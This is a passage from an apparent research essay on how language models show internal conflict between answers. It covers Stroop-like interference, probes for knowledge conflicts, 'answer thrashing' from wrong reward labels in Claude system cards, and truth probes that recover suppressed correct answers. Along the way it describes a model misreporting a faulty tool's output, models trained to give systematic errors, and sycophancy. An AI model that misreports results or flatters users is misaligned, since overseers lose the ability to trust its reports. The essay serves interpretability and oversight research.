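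Stronger models may also show less interference in their final answers. *CogBattery* included no closed models, but *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three on a sorting task whose rule either fits or violates common associations, such as between gender and careers. Violating the gender–career association lowered Claude Sonnet 4's chance of following the rule by 8.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.7, while GPT-5 showed almost no effect.

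### After a conflict trial

People do better on an incongruent trial when the previous trial was also incongruent. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested 13 models for the same effect. Each image contained two coloured words, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The two words never shared a colour, either as word or as ink, which removes the repetitions that complicated early human experiments. Twelve of the 13 models gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word was incongruent. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, answered everything correctly, so it had little room to improve.

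A simpler explanation than increased control is that conflict clarifies the task, a possibility Hu acknowledges. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" is right whether the task is to read the word or name the ink. If the first word is "red" in blue ink, the model has already written "blue" by the time it reaches the second word, and that answer is an example of naming the ink.

Hu also used a close relative of a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, into features. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on an incongruent word that followed another incongruent word than on one that followed a congruent word. When Hu ablated this group, setting its features to zero while the model ran, errors on incongruent words rose from 17.5% to 59.2% after a congruent word and from 2.5% to 20.8% after an incongruent one. Errors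 on congruent words barely changed.

This is good evidence that the features help the model give the right answer under conflict, but it doesn't show that they detect conflict. They are active in many unrelated contexts and have no clear interpretation, and after the ablation the model sometimes wrote "ink" in place of a colour. They may serve a general function that becomes critical only when the task is hard. Ablating other features that are equally active would help test this.

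### Interference behind a correct answer

Accuracy can miss much of the conflict between two responses, because the model may still answer correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured interference in such cases. A prompt states that in this document "doctor" means "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the ordinary meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class", and keeps the same two possible answers.

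The score is the log-probability of "forest" minus the log-probability of "hospital", and interference is the average score on the control prompts minus the score on the conflict prompt. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the controls averaged 16.64 and the conflict prompt scored 8.03, so the interference was 8.61 nats (natural-log units). The model favoured "forest" over "hospital" by odds of about 17 million to one in the controls and about 3,000 to one under conflict. It would almost always answer correctly in both cases.

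Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. It tended to grow with the strength of the old association, as in Stroop's experiment. Interference rose by about 0.09 nats for each extra nat by which a model preferred the familiar word without any redefinition. This relationship disappeared when the prompt redefined a word as its opposite, although that is the closest match to the original Stroop task.

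Wang also copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt in five small models. Doing this at three words (the redefined word, its new meaning and the word in the question) restored 92–106% of the lost margin. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different item, the score for the familiar answer still fell, but the score for the right answer fell much further. Resolving the conflict therefore requires the model to retain the right answer as well as suppress the familiar one.

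### Clashes between memory and context

A model's stored knowledge can also conflict with a passage in its prompt. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with passages that either agreed with or contradicted the answer it gave from memory. They trained a probe for each layer to tell the two cases apart, using the layer's activations just before the model began its answer. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers, improved from about layer 8 and reached about 90% accuracy at layer 14 of 32.

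A second set of probes predicted whether the answer would follow the passage or the model's memory, and their accuracy peaked around layer 16. The researchers infer that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), the full version of this work, also found that the conflict signal was clearest in the middle layers and weakened later. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) found that when instructions from different roles conflict, probes can predict which one the model will obey even earlier, with accuracy levelling off near layer 10.

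The depth at which a probe can detect conflict depends on the kind of conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied passages that contradict one another. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random conflict case above a random conflict-free one, so 0.5 is guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers for most of their six conflict types. Conflicts about dates became detectable in earlier layers than those that required reasoning or outside knowledge. Yet the model correctly answered only 19.5% of the questions with conflicting dates, so the activations can contain a clear sign of conflict that does little to help the model answer.

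Most of these probes detect a conflict but don't show that two answers are active. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gets closer to response conflict by measuring each side separately. The prompts contained worked examples, a minority of which followed a wrong rule. One probe tested for the right rule and another for the wrong one, and the results suggest that models encode both in their intermediate layers. But a model could encode a rule without preparing an answer that follows it, simply because the rule appears in the prompt.

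A conflict in the prompt also doesn't have to affect every step of the model's reasoning. Tang, Wang and colleagues (*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, 2026) call a contradiction in the input an objective conflict, and one that affects a particular reasoning step an effective conflict. They collected more than 7,500 chains of thought on inputs with built-in contradictions, and the conflict became effective in 78–90% of them, depending on the model. Linear probes reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99 using the highest score in each stretch of text.

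Individual tokens were much harder to classify. The probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens involve conflict, which is typical of these chains, only about one flagged token in five would be a real conflict. Another language model produced the training labels by marking conflicts in the written reasoning, so the probe may partly be recognising contradictions that are visible in the text.

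It is also unclear whether these probes detect conflict in general. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether an answer to a factual question relied on the model's memory or on the prompt, then applied them to programming tasks. Accuracy was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it peaked at 80.65% in layers 18–21 of the largest model.

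Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found that a high probe score can be weak evidence. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split biographies containing an altered year into separate claims, and the model sometimes restored the true year from memory. A probe trained on ordinary conflicts between memory and context separated the restored years from the copied ones with an AUC of up to 0.98. But random directions in the same activations had AUCs from about 0.1 to 0.9. After correction for the number of layers tested, the probe outperformed the random directions only at the last layer, and even that result depended on how Yen drew them. The two groups of claims were small and differed in several ways, so many arbitrary directions could separate them. Probe results without a random-direction baseline, including some of the high AUCs above, are therefore weaker evidence than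 their scores suggest.

### Four ways to measure conflict

A model's probabilities can be more informative about its answers than asking it how sure it is, so it makes sense to start with them. Hou and colleagues found that, in 41 models that allowed a fair comparison, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers to general-knowledge questions with an AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence.

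The product of the two leading answers' probabilities adapts the human conflict formula. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2011) uses the same calculation for the brain, multiplying the activity of units for leftward and rightward eye movements. To apply it to the triangle problem from earlier, a researcher would:

1. Stop the model's text just before the answer, for example after "The area is".
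2. Find the probability of each possible answer, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens if it has more than one.
3. Add together different ways of writing the same answer, so that "24" and "24.0" don't count as rivals.
4. Multiply the two largest totals.

Entropy instead measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers. Its formula is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each answer. For an even split between 24 and 48, it is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69 nats. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. A search for high entropy would therefore rank the ten-way guess well above the competition between two strong candidates.

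A third approach is to sample several answers and see how often they differ. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, and each sample can include a full chain of thought. The chance that two samples differ is 1 − Σ p², which has the same weakness as entropy.

| Answer probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Product of top two | Chance two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
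| Ten at 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| One at 0.88, twelve at 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| One at 0.98, one at 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The third row shows why a better entropy threshold wouldn't help. A model that strongly favours one answer and has a long tail of unlikely ones has almost the same entropy as a model split evenly between two answers, but the product distinguishes them.

But all three measures fail on the last row, and training on a bad label may well produce that case. If the model answers 48 with a probability of 0.98, eight samples will all agree about 85% of the time. Yen found that flagging claims that change between samples gave an AUC of only 0.508 on the restored years, because the model restored them consistently. The interference in the "doctor" example was revealed only by comparison with a control prompt. The product would have missed it too, because "hospital"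 was 3,000 times less likely than "forest".

Reading out the answer layer by layer might reveal a competing answer that is dropped before the output. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final conversion to words to the activations at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used it on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as asking for the capital of Illinois, where Springfield is correct and Chicago is tempting. At each layer they calculated the log-odds, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one.

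Suppose the log-odds over five layers are −0.5, −2, −1, +1 and +3. They favour Chicago by up to 2 nats before switching to Springfield, so the "change of mind" score is 2. If they had ended at −0.5, still favouring Chicago, the score would be 1.5, the amount they rose from their lowest point. The "time to decision" is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, which here is the fourth.

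In 18 language models, decisions generally came in later layers when there was a tempting wrong answer. Shifts from one answer to the other were also larger for questions about capitals and animal categories, but not for logic problems or for questions where a gender stereotype contradicted the context. On the capitals questions, OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, typically favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the right one in later layers. Across all layers, GPT-2 favoured the tempting city and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one.

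This gives researchers a substitute for response time, measured in layers instead of milliseconds. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) offers some support from vision. When people picked the odd one out among images of objects, their average response times rose with the layer at which a vision model settled on the right answer (r = 0.796). The correlation fell to 0.159 after controlling for the model's confidence, so most of the match may reflect general difficulty.

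The sign of a bad label would be the reverse of the Illinois pattern, with 24 ahead in the middle layers and 48 ahead at the end. The readout can detect this only if the model can work out 24 in a single pass through its layers, which is plausible for a simple triangle. On a harder problem, the activations may not contain the right answer until the model has written out the steps.

### Conflict from training instead of the prompt

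The human analogy is strongest for interference. Models make errors that match the distractor, and stronger habits usually interfere more. The analogy is much weaker for control, because the improvement after conflict has a simpler explanation and nobody has identified a general conflict monitor in a language model, like the monitor Botvinick and colleagues proposed for the brain.

The source of the conflict is a bigger problem than either for detecting bad rewards. In almost all of these experiments, the prompt supplies at least one side of the conflict, such as the distracting word or the contradictory passage, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the prompt is odd. The triangle problem, by contrast, doesn't mention 48, and the model's tendency to write that number comes only from past updates to its weights.

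Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, come closest to this situation. They trained GPT2-XL on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, the training data included two versions of the biography that disagreed on one fact, such as where the person studied. They also trained a comparison model on the same people with the contradictory versions removed. They then asked for the disputed facts in prompts that contained no contradiction, and used the logit lens to measure entropy at each layer.

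Entropy fell in both models until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the comparison model but rose towards 1 in the model with conflicting facts. The two models differ only in the contradictions, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference. The other three models tested showed the same late split.

The team found no attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that resolve such conflicts in general. Their interventions also worked less well on real-world facts. Copying activations from the comparison model at layer 44 of GPT2-XL changed the answer in 9.4% of cases for real-world facts, compared with 21.4% for invented people.

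This conflict also differs from one caused by a bad reward. The model learned both facts by reading them, whereas a rewarded 48 would compete with an answer the model has to calculate. But if conflicts created by training tend to appear in the last layers, a probe built for contradictory passages could miss them, because it works best in the middle of the network.

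## What happened when Claude was trained on wrong answer labels?

The triangle problem comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety that Anthropic published in February 2026. During training, the model worked out that the area was 24 cm² but kept writing 48, and its reasoning filled up with complaints about the mistake. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and at first attributed it to wrong reward labels. Two months later, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that thrashing can also have other causes.

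### From 24 to a boxed 48

Anthropic printed an abridged transcript that starts near the end of the algebra. The model has reached −½S = −12, where S is the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model writes S = 48 with a tick beside it and comments that this is interesting. It then redoes the multiplication, gets 24, and confirms that S = 24, but gives 48 as its final answer on the next line.

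It then repeatedly tries to correct itself and fails. It writes that it keeps putting 48 by accident, and soon afterwards that the answer is 48. It insists on 24 in capital letters, blames a demon, decides to accept 48 and move on, returns to 24, and finally writes that its fingers are possessed and it is going to type 48. The solution it submits includes none of this. It multiplies by −2 to get S = 24 on one line and puts 48 in the answer box on the next.

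The first 48 appears in the middle of the algebra, so the model's tendency to write 48 wasn't confined to the final answer. Forgetting to halve base times height would give 48 instead of 24. The wrong label may have come from that mistake, and the model could in principle make the same mistake on its own. But people who find an arithmetic mistake can normally correct it and move on. This model redid the calculation correctly and kept writing 48, which suggests that arithmetic wasn't the source of the error.

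Anthropic's explanation is that the answer the model had internalised from the wrong label conflicted with its correct reasoning.

If the update rule resembles GRPO, the wrong label also makes recovery harder, because training reinforces all the text of an attempt that ends in 48, including the thrashing. But an attempt that goes straight to 48 gets the same reward as one that thrashes first. Thrashing may therefore be a passing stage between answering 24 and answering 48 without hesitation. In describing the transcript, Anthropic doesn't say when in training it occurred or how often the model had already seen the problem.

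Similar episodes had occurred with Claude Opus 4.5. Another Claude model reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts from Opus 4.6, and thrashing was among the three most common kinds of concerning behaviour it found. Anthropic saw no thrashing in ordinary pilot use. That fits the explanation, since few users would ask a question that the model had trained on with a wrong label.

### Where the 48 came from

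Anthropic traced the 48 with an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contributed to a particular output. Researchers start from the token the model wrote and find the features that made it more likely. They then find the earlier features that activated those, and continue back to the prompt. This led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active on the problem statement, before the model had done any of the work.

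That timing makes a slip in the algebra an unlikely source. It doesn't quite prove that the model had memorised the answer, because a model can also calculate while it reads. The same system card describes a faulty tool that returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer was 491. The model had worked out the right answer before it called the tool, and it reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic's attribution graph contained two competing mechanisms, one drawing on an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result and the other on an "ends in 91" feature from the question itself. A "say 48" feature on the triangle problem could likewise come from a quick calculation that left out the factor of one half.

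In the tool example, the researchers traced both answers, 491 and 492, inside the model. For the triangle, the published analysis traces only 48, and the evidence for 24 comes from what the model wrote. Some mechanism for 24 was presumably active too, since the model kept deriving it. A graph showing both answers just before the model wrote a number would be much more direct evidence of response conflict.

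Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer (then called an activation oracle), a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Researchers fine-tuned an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 to take in activations from chosen tokens and write 256 tokens of explanation. For one token in the triangle problem, the verbalizer described a classic geometry problem and gave "the standard answer" as 48. This wording suggests that Claude recalled the answer from memory rather than quickly calculating it.

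But the verbalizer's wording isn't always reliable. Anthropic illustrates the method with the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The verbalizer's output correctly indicated that the next line was likely to mention a rabbit, but it misquoted the first line and suggested that the text was casual internet writing from about 2015–2020. In the faulty-tool example, the verbalizer described the model as about to deceive the user. But the attribution graph showed that 491 came from the earlier calculation, and Anthropic concluded that the model represented its report as misleading only after writing it. A verbalizer can therefore describe what the activations represent without explaining what caused the answer.

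The verbalizer might also have supplied the 48 from its own memory. It began as a copy of the model it describes, and if that copy had already trained on the triangle problem, it might have recognised the problem from the activations.

Two further experiments would strengthen the case for memorisation. Researchers could look for the "say 48" feature in a snapshot saved before the model trained on this problem, where it should be missing if the label taught it. They could also suppress the feature in the later model and see whether it then writes 24. Anthropic's account of the triangle problem includes neither experiment. Memorisation is by far the most likely explanation, because training did reward 48, but this part of the analysis covers only one transcript.

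### Features for panic, frustration and slips

Anthropic also found three emotion-related features that were active during thrashing. It found them with a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that this feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, excluding spurious activations. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually of misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many thrashing transcripts. A frustration feature was active in some of them and in other episodes where the model got stuck.

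In one of those other episodes, the model was trying to evaluate an integral I and arrived at this equation:

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4)

Multiplying out the bracket leaves I = I, which is true but does not help solve the problem. The model wrote an exclamation about finding another tautology, and the frustration feature was active. The problem was simply difficult. There was no competing second answer, and Anthropic mentions no fault in the label.

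The feature for admitting slips seems the most specific to thrashing, but it may add little to a text search. The triangle transcript is full of remarks about writing 48 by mistake, and a feature for such remarks ought to be active on them. To reveal more than the text does, a feature would have to become active before the model admits a slip, or in episodes where it never admits one. The panic feature does become active without visible distress, but Anthropic doesn't report whether those chains of thought involved two competing answers or were just long and hard.

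### Thrashing on memorised sequences

Anthropic revised its explanation in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model also thrashed in other situations, such as on variable names in code, so wrong labels are not always the cause. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences can cause thrashing, whether or not they are answers.

*Answer Thrashing*, a short set of notes on the card, describes the card's two examples. In one, the model keeps writing 81.0 mW (milliwatts) although it knows the answer is 405 or 810. In the other, it tries to type the name UseDefaultIfEmpty but keeps producing UseFieldNameByDefault, and says it literally can't help itself.

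The number could still come from a wrong label, since 81.0 looks like 810 with a misplaced decimal point. The variable name is harder to explain that way, because a grader that runs tests has no stored answer for a name. Perhaps UseFieldNameByDefault appeared many times in training, and the model now tends to continue with it after "Use", which begins both names. Correct rewards may also have contributed, because training would have made the name more likely if programs containing it passed their tests.

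This makes thrashing more like the Stroop task. A memorised variable name, like the habit of reading, is useful in the right context but interferes in others. Thrashing is therefore evidence that a strong habit is competing with the model's current reasoning, and a wrong label is only one way to create such a habit.

A memorised sequence explains the first error better than it explains the long loop that follows. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026), a commentary on a later system card, suggests that once an error has happened, a model that predicts tokens would predict it again. After five rounds of writing 48 and apologising, a sixth round is a natural continuation of the text. If that is right, the number of repetitions is a poor measure of how strong the original conflict was. Researchers could test the idea by deleting the earlier rounds and letting the model continue from its correct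 derivation.

Most episodes in Mythos Preview ended better than the triangle episode, with the model recovering and either completing its task or giving the user the correct response. Occasionally it gave up and submitted an empty answer, such as an empty list. Someone who saw only the final answer would notice nothing unusual when the model recovered, and would see an ordinary failure when it gave up.

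Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in "on the order of 0.01%" of transcripts and that it was around 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, which could have been caused by fewer wrong labels or by a model that recovers sooner.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that a developer who followed up every activation of the panic feature would mostly find something other than thrashing. If 0.01% is the thrashing rate for Mythos Preview, as the wording suggests, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.01% ÷ 0.3 = 0.033%. The panic feature was active in 0.5% of Opus 4.6's episodes, so even if it was active in every thrashing episode, those would make up at most about one in 15 of its activations. If the true rate for Mythos Preview was anywhere from 0.003% to 0.03%, that maximum would be between 2% and 20%.

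### Emotion vectors from first error to recovery

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tracked emotion vectors, which are directions in the activations that represent emotion concepts. It averaged the readings over 40 examples of thrashing.

Vectors for negative emotions, particularly "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", spiked when the model first gave the wrong answer. They stayed high throughout the thrashing and returned to their usual level when the model recovered. Vectors for "safe", "content" and "calm" dropped at the first error and rose again once the thrashing stopped.

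When the model first writes the wrong answer, it usually hasn't written any complaint about it yet, so angry wording is unlikely to explain the initial spike. But the averages don't show whether the change begins just before the wrong answer or just after it. A change beforehand would suggest that two answers were competing, whereas if it came afterwards, the model may have detected its mistake, and the signal would be more like the brain wave that follows human errors.

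Later in the loop, the text probably explains more of the reading, because by then the model may be writing in capitals about demons. "Stubborn" also fairly describes a passage that keeps returning to the same number.

An average over known cases of thrashing also doesn't measure how well the pattern would identify new ones. Measuring that would require readings from ordinary episodes and from other kinds of failure. Anthropic found that vectors for desperation and frustration also rise when the model repeatedly fails at other tasks.

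In another test in the same card, these vectors only loosely matched the emotion a reader would see. The model answered 450 questions, and Anthropic compared the vector readings with a language model's ratings of the emotion expressed in each answer. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is). Some of the disagreements came from answers that described an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote about "something that functions like resistance". The rating model scored the emotion expressed at 1.2 out of 10, while the readings for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their average.

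A high reading can therefore mean that the text is about an emotion, and it doesn't establish whether the model feels anything. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude. When it interviewed Opus 4.6 about thrashing, one instance argued that if such a system can have bad experiences, one would expect them when what it computes conflicts with what it is compelled to do. The argument is reasonable, but a model trained on human writing could produce it whether or not the model had any experiences.

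### Later Claude models

System cards for later models describe some related behaviour but contain little about the cause of thrashing. According to Mowshowitz, thrashing was 70% less frequent in Claude Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6, the same reduction as for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic offered no hypothesis about why it happens. Mowshowitz also describes "extreme uncertainty", in which the model repeatedly checks its answer for mistakes. Mild forms occurred in 0.1% of episodes, about ten times as often as thrashing. The card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also reports that a small number of training episodes showed apparent frustration or distress at the prospect of failure, at rates similar to or below those of Mythos Preview.

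Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, also reports on this kind of uncertainty. Researchers sampled 2,000 transcripts at regular intervals during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and had a language model judge their emotional tone. It classed 22% of episodes as frustrated, up from 18% for Opus 4.7. The average tone was also more negative than in earlier models for the first 80% of post-training. Anthropic believes this was mainly because more chains of thought contained sustained uncertainty.

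In its example, the model has to decide which local network names a program should recognise. It calls one list final, then adds a name and calls the new list final. It writes that it will stop second-guessing itself, then reverses its decision several more times, swearing as it does, and ends with the list it started with.

This resembles thrashing, in which a model writes one answer while stating that it means another. Here, though, the model writes the answer it has chosen each time and then changes its choice. An ambiguous task or a close decision could cause this indecision without a memorised answer. Counting only how often the answer changed would not distinguish the two.

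Sustained uncertainty and swearing both declined by the end of post-training. Anthropic believes the decline was genuine, and not just a change in what the model wrote, because it had not penalised the model for expressing either. It reports estimates of how common these two behaviours were, but no count of thrashing. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's affect in training as neutral to mildly positive, but that overall description doesn't show whether the model still thrashes once in 10,000 episodes.

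### How often does a wrong label cause thrashing?

A developer using thrashing to find wrong labels would need two rates that neither the Opus 4.6 card nor the Mythos Preview card provides. One is the share of thrashing cases in which the label is wrong. Anthropic first wrote that it "often" saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and later that wrong labels are "not always" the cause. Both statements could be true whether the share is 30% or 90%.

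The share of thrashing episodes with a wrong label is meaningful only when compared with the share among all episodes. Suppose 5% of all episodes have a wrong label. If half of the thrashing episodes do, checking 100 of them would turn up about 50 wrong labels, ten times as many as checking 100 random episodes. If only 5% of thrashing episodes do, checking them is no better than checking random ones.

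Like other measures of conflict, thrashing doesn't identify the right answer. If the label were correct and the model's reasoning were wrong, the model might apologise in much the same way for writing the right answer.

The share of wrongly labelled episodes that lead to thrashing is also unknown, but Anthropic's estimate that 0.01% of all episodes involve thrashing limits how high it could be. In a million episodes, about 100 would involve thrashing. If 1% of episodes had wrong labels, that would be 10,000 episodes, so at most about 1% of them could involve thrashing.

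Developers would have more than one chance to catch each bad label, because the model attempts each problem many times. The table shows the ceiling for several error rates, and the chance of seeing thrashing at least once in 80 attempts at a wrongly labelled problem.

| Episodes with a wrong label | Highest possible share with thrashing | Chance of at least one case in 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|
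| 0.1% | 10% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 15% | 0.07% | 5% |

These figures are generous because they assume that every case of thrashing comes from a wrong label and that the cases are spread evenly over the wrongly labelled problems. If a few problems produce most of the thrashing, developers would catch fewer bad labels.

Some of the missed labels, however, would be harmless because the model never gives the answers they reward. The more worrying misses are labels that repeat the model's own mistakes and those whose wrong answer the model now gives without hesitation.

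## Does the correct answer stay inside a model that was rewarded for another one?

A model that has fully learned the wrong label answers 48, and its text shows no sign of a problem. Its activations might still favour 24. Researchers can check by training a probe on problems whose answers they trust, then applying it to the triangle problem. Such probes have recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones, even after reinforcement learning had rewarded the wrong ones. But training can shift a probe's readings, and an answer that a probe recovers may not have affected the model's behaviour.

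### How a truth probe works

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, trains its probe in a typical way. Researchers pair each question with a correct answer and a wrong one, preferably one the model itself produced. They run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token. For each layer, they fit a logistic regression as a probe that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They keep the probe that best separates correct from wrong answers on a second set of questions and measure its performance on a third.

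The gap between knowledge and output is the probe's log-odds for the correct answer minus the output's. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the probe gives 24 a probability of 0.9, but the model writes 24 with a probability of only 0.2:

- Probe: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20
- Output: ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39
- Gap: 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58 (from unrounded values)

In other words, the odds of 24 are 36 times as high in the probe's reading as in the output.

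A large gap doesn't always mean a wrong answer. If the probe gives 24 a probability of 0.99 and the output gives it 0.7, the gap is 3.75, although the model usually answers correctly. And if the model spreads its probability over many answers, 24 could be the most likely one with a probability of only 0.2. It is therefore safer to compare only 24 and 48, and to check that the probe ranks one higher while the output ranks the other higher.

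Testing the probe on ordinary questions isn't enough either. Models answer many of those correctly, so a probe that predicts what the model will say can score nearly as well as one that identifies the correct answer. Only questions that the model gets wrong but could have answered correctly can distinguish the two probes.

### Models fine-tuned to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such cases deliberately. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 models.

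"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" finetuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" was. It trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have repeated the errors on Bob's prompts, but most probes in the middle layers still predicted the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

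In a harder test, the team trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the difference between them.

In later layers, some probes switched to following the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe scored close to the best on Alice's questions. Choosing the best-scoring layer, as in the recipe above, risks producing a probe that tracks what the model is about to say.

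These models are a favourable case for finding the correct answer inside the model, because they still had to give Alice the right answers. A model trained on the mislabelled triangle needs the area formula for other triangles, but it isn't rewarded for retaining the correct answer, 24, for this one.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs can exist without any faulty reward. Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe outperformed every output-based score on factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the right answer by hand and had the probe score it with the others. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

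Reinforcement learning would struggle to bring out such answers even with a correct label, because groups of eight attempts would almost never contain one. A gap on the triangle problem might also predate the wrong label, so researchers would need to measure it in a snapshot from before the model trained on the problem.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model chose wrongly, a probe on its last layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of cases, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

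Much of this knowledge may be less hidden than it seems. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model (0.6 billion parameters) whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, which looks like strong evidence of concealed knowledge.

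But the model's output probabilities contained most of the same information. The margin, meaning the log-probability of YES minus that of NO, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins, but every margin was positive, so the model always answered YES. Raising the cutoff above zero increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared, with AUCs of 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the margin.

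A general bias towards one answer can therefore look like suppressed knowledge in the gap measure on every question it affects. Researchers can correct for it by subtracting the average gap on similar problems with reliable labels. If the triangle's gap is 3.58 and other geometry problems average 3.4, its gap is not unusual. The bias need not come from reward training. Villuri and colleagues found a strong lean towards YES in the 0.6-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning.

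### Belief or inference from the text?

A truth probe can use anything that tends to accompany right answers. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still picked out valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, down from 0.962 with them. Much of the original score therefore came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When the invalid conclusions were made by swapping who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Plausibility can't explain that difference, because the probe needed activations that reflected the premises.

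The problem is worse when models write their own answers. In a 4-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier using ten visible features, such as the length and completeness of the answer, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which made many of the wrong answers easy to spot.

*No Answer Needed* (2025) used a probe on activations recorded before a model began to write to predict whether its answer would be correct. Such a probe may be measuring how easy the question is. It could give the triangle question a high score because the geometry is simple, even if the score contains no information about 24 or 48. Scoring both answers to the same question removes this problem, since the difficulty is the same for each.

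These controls leave open whether a probe detects an answer the model has computed or computes the answer itself from the text. Villuri and colleagues tested this with a maze task, in which an ant follows a list of moves and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. The text always determines the answer, but the probe scored only 0.581 on paths of four to six moves, which were too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps. It scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves. A linear probe evidently can't do the calculation itself, so a high score suggests that the model has done at least part of it.

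The result counts as a belief only if the information also affects what the model does. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides some evidence of such an effect. It found that pushing a model's activations along a direction associated with believing an answer changed how often the model retracted that answer. The same test on the triangle would be to push the activations towards 24 and see whether the model becomes more likely to write it.

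### Training on approval

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong, looks like an example of a rewarded answer replacing the right one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared models' preferences, layer by layer, on the same questions with and without a user's wrong opinion. The two conditions diverged at around layers 16–19, where the model increasingly favoured the correct answer if the opinion was absent and the user's answer if it was present.

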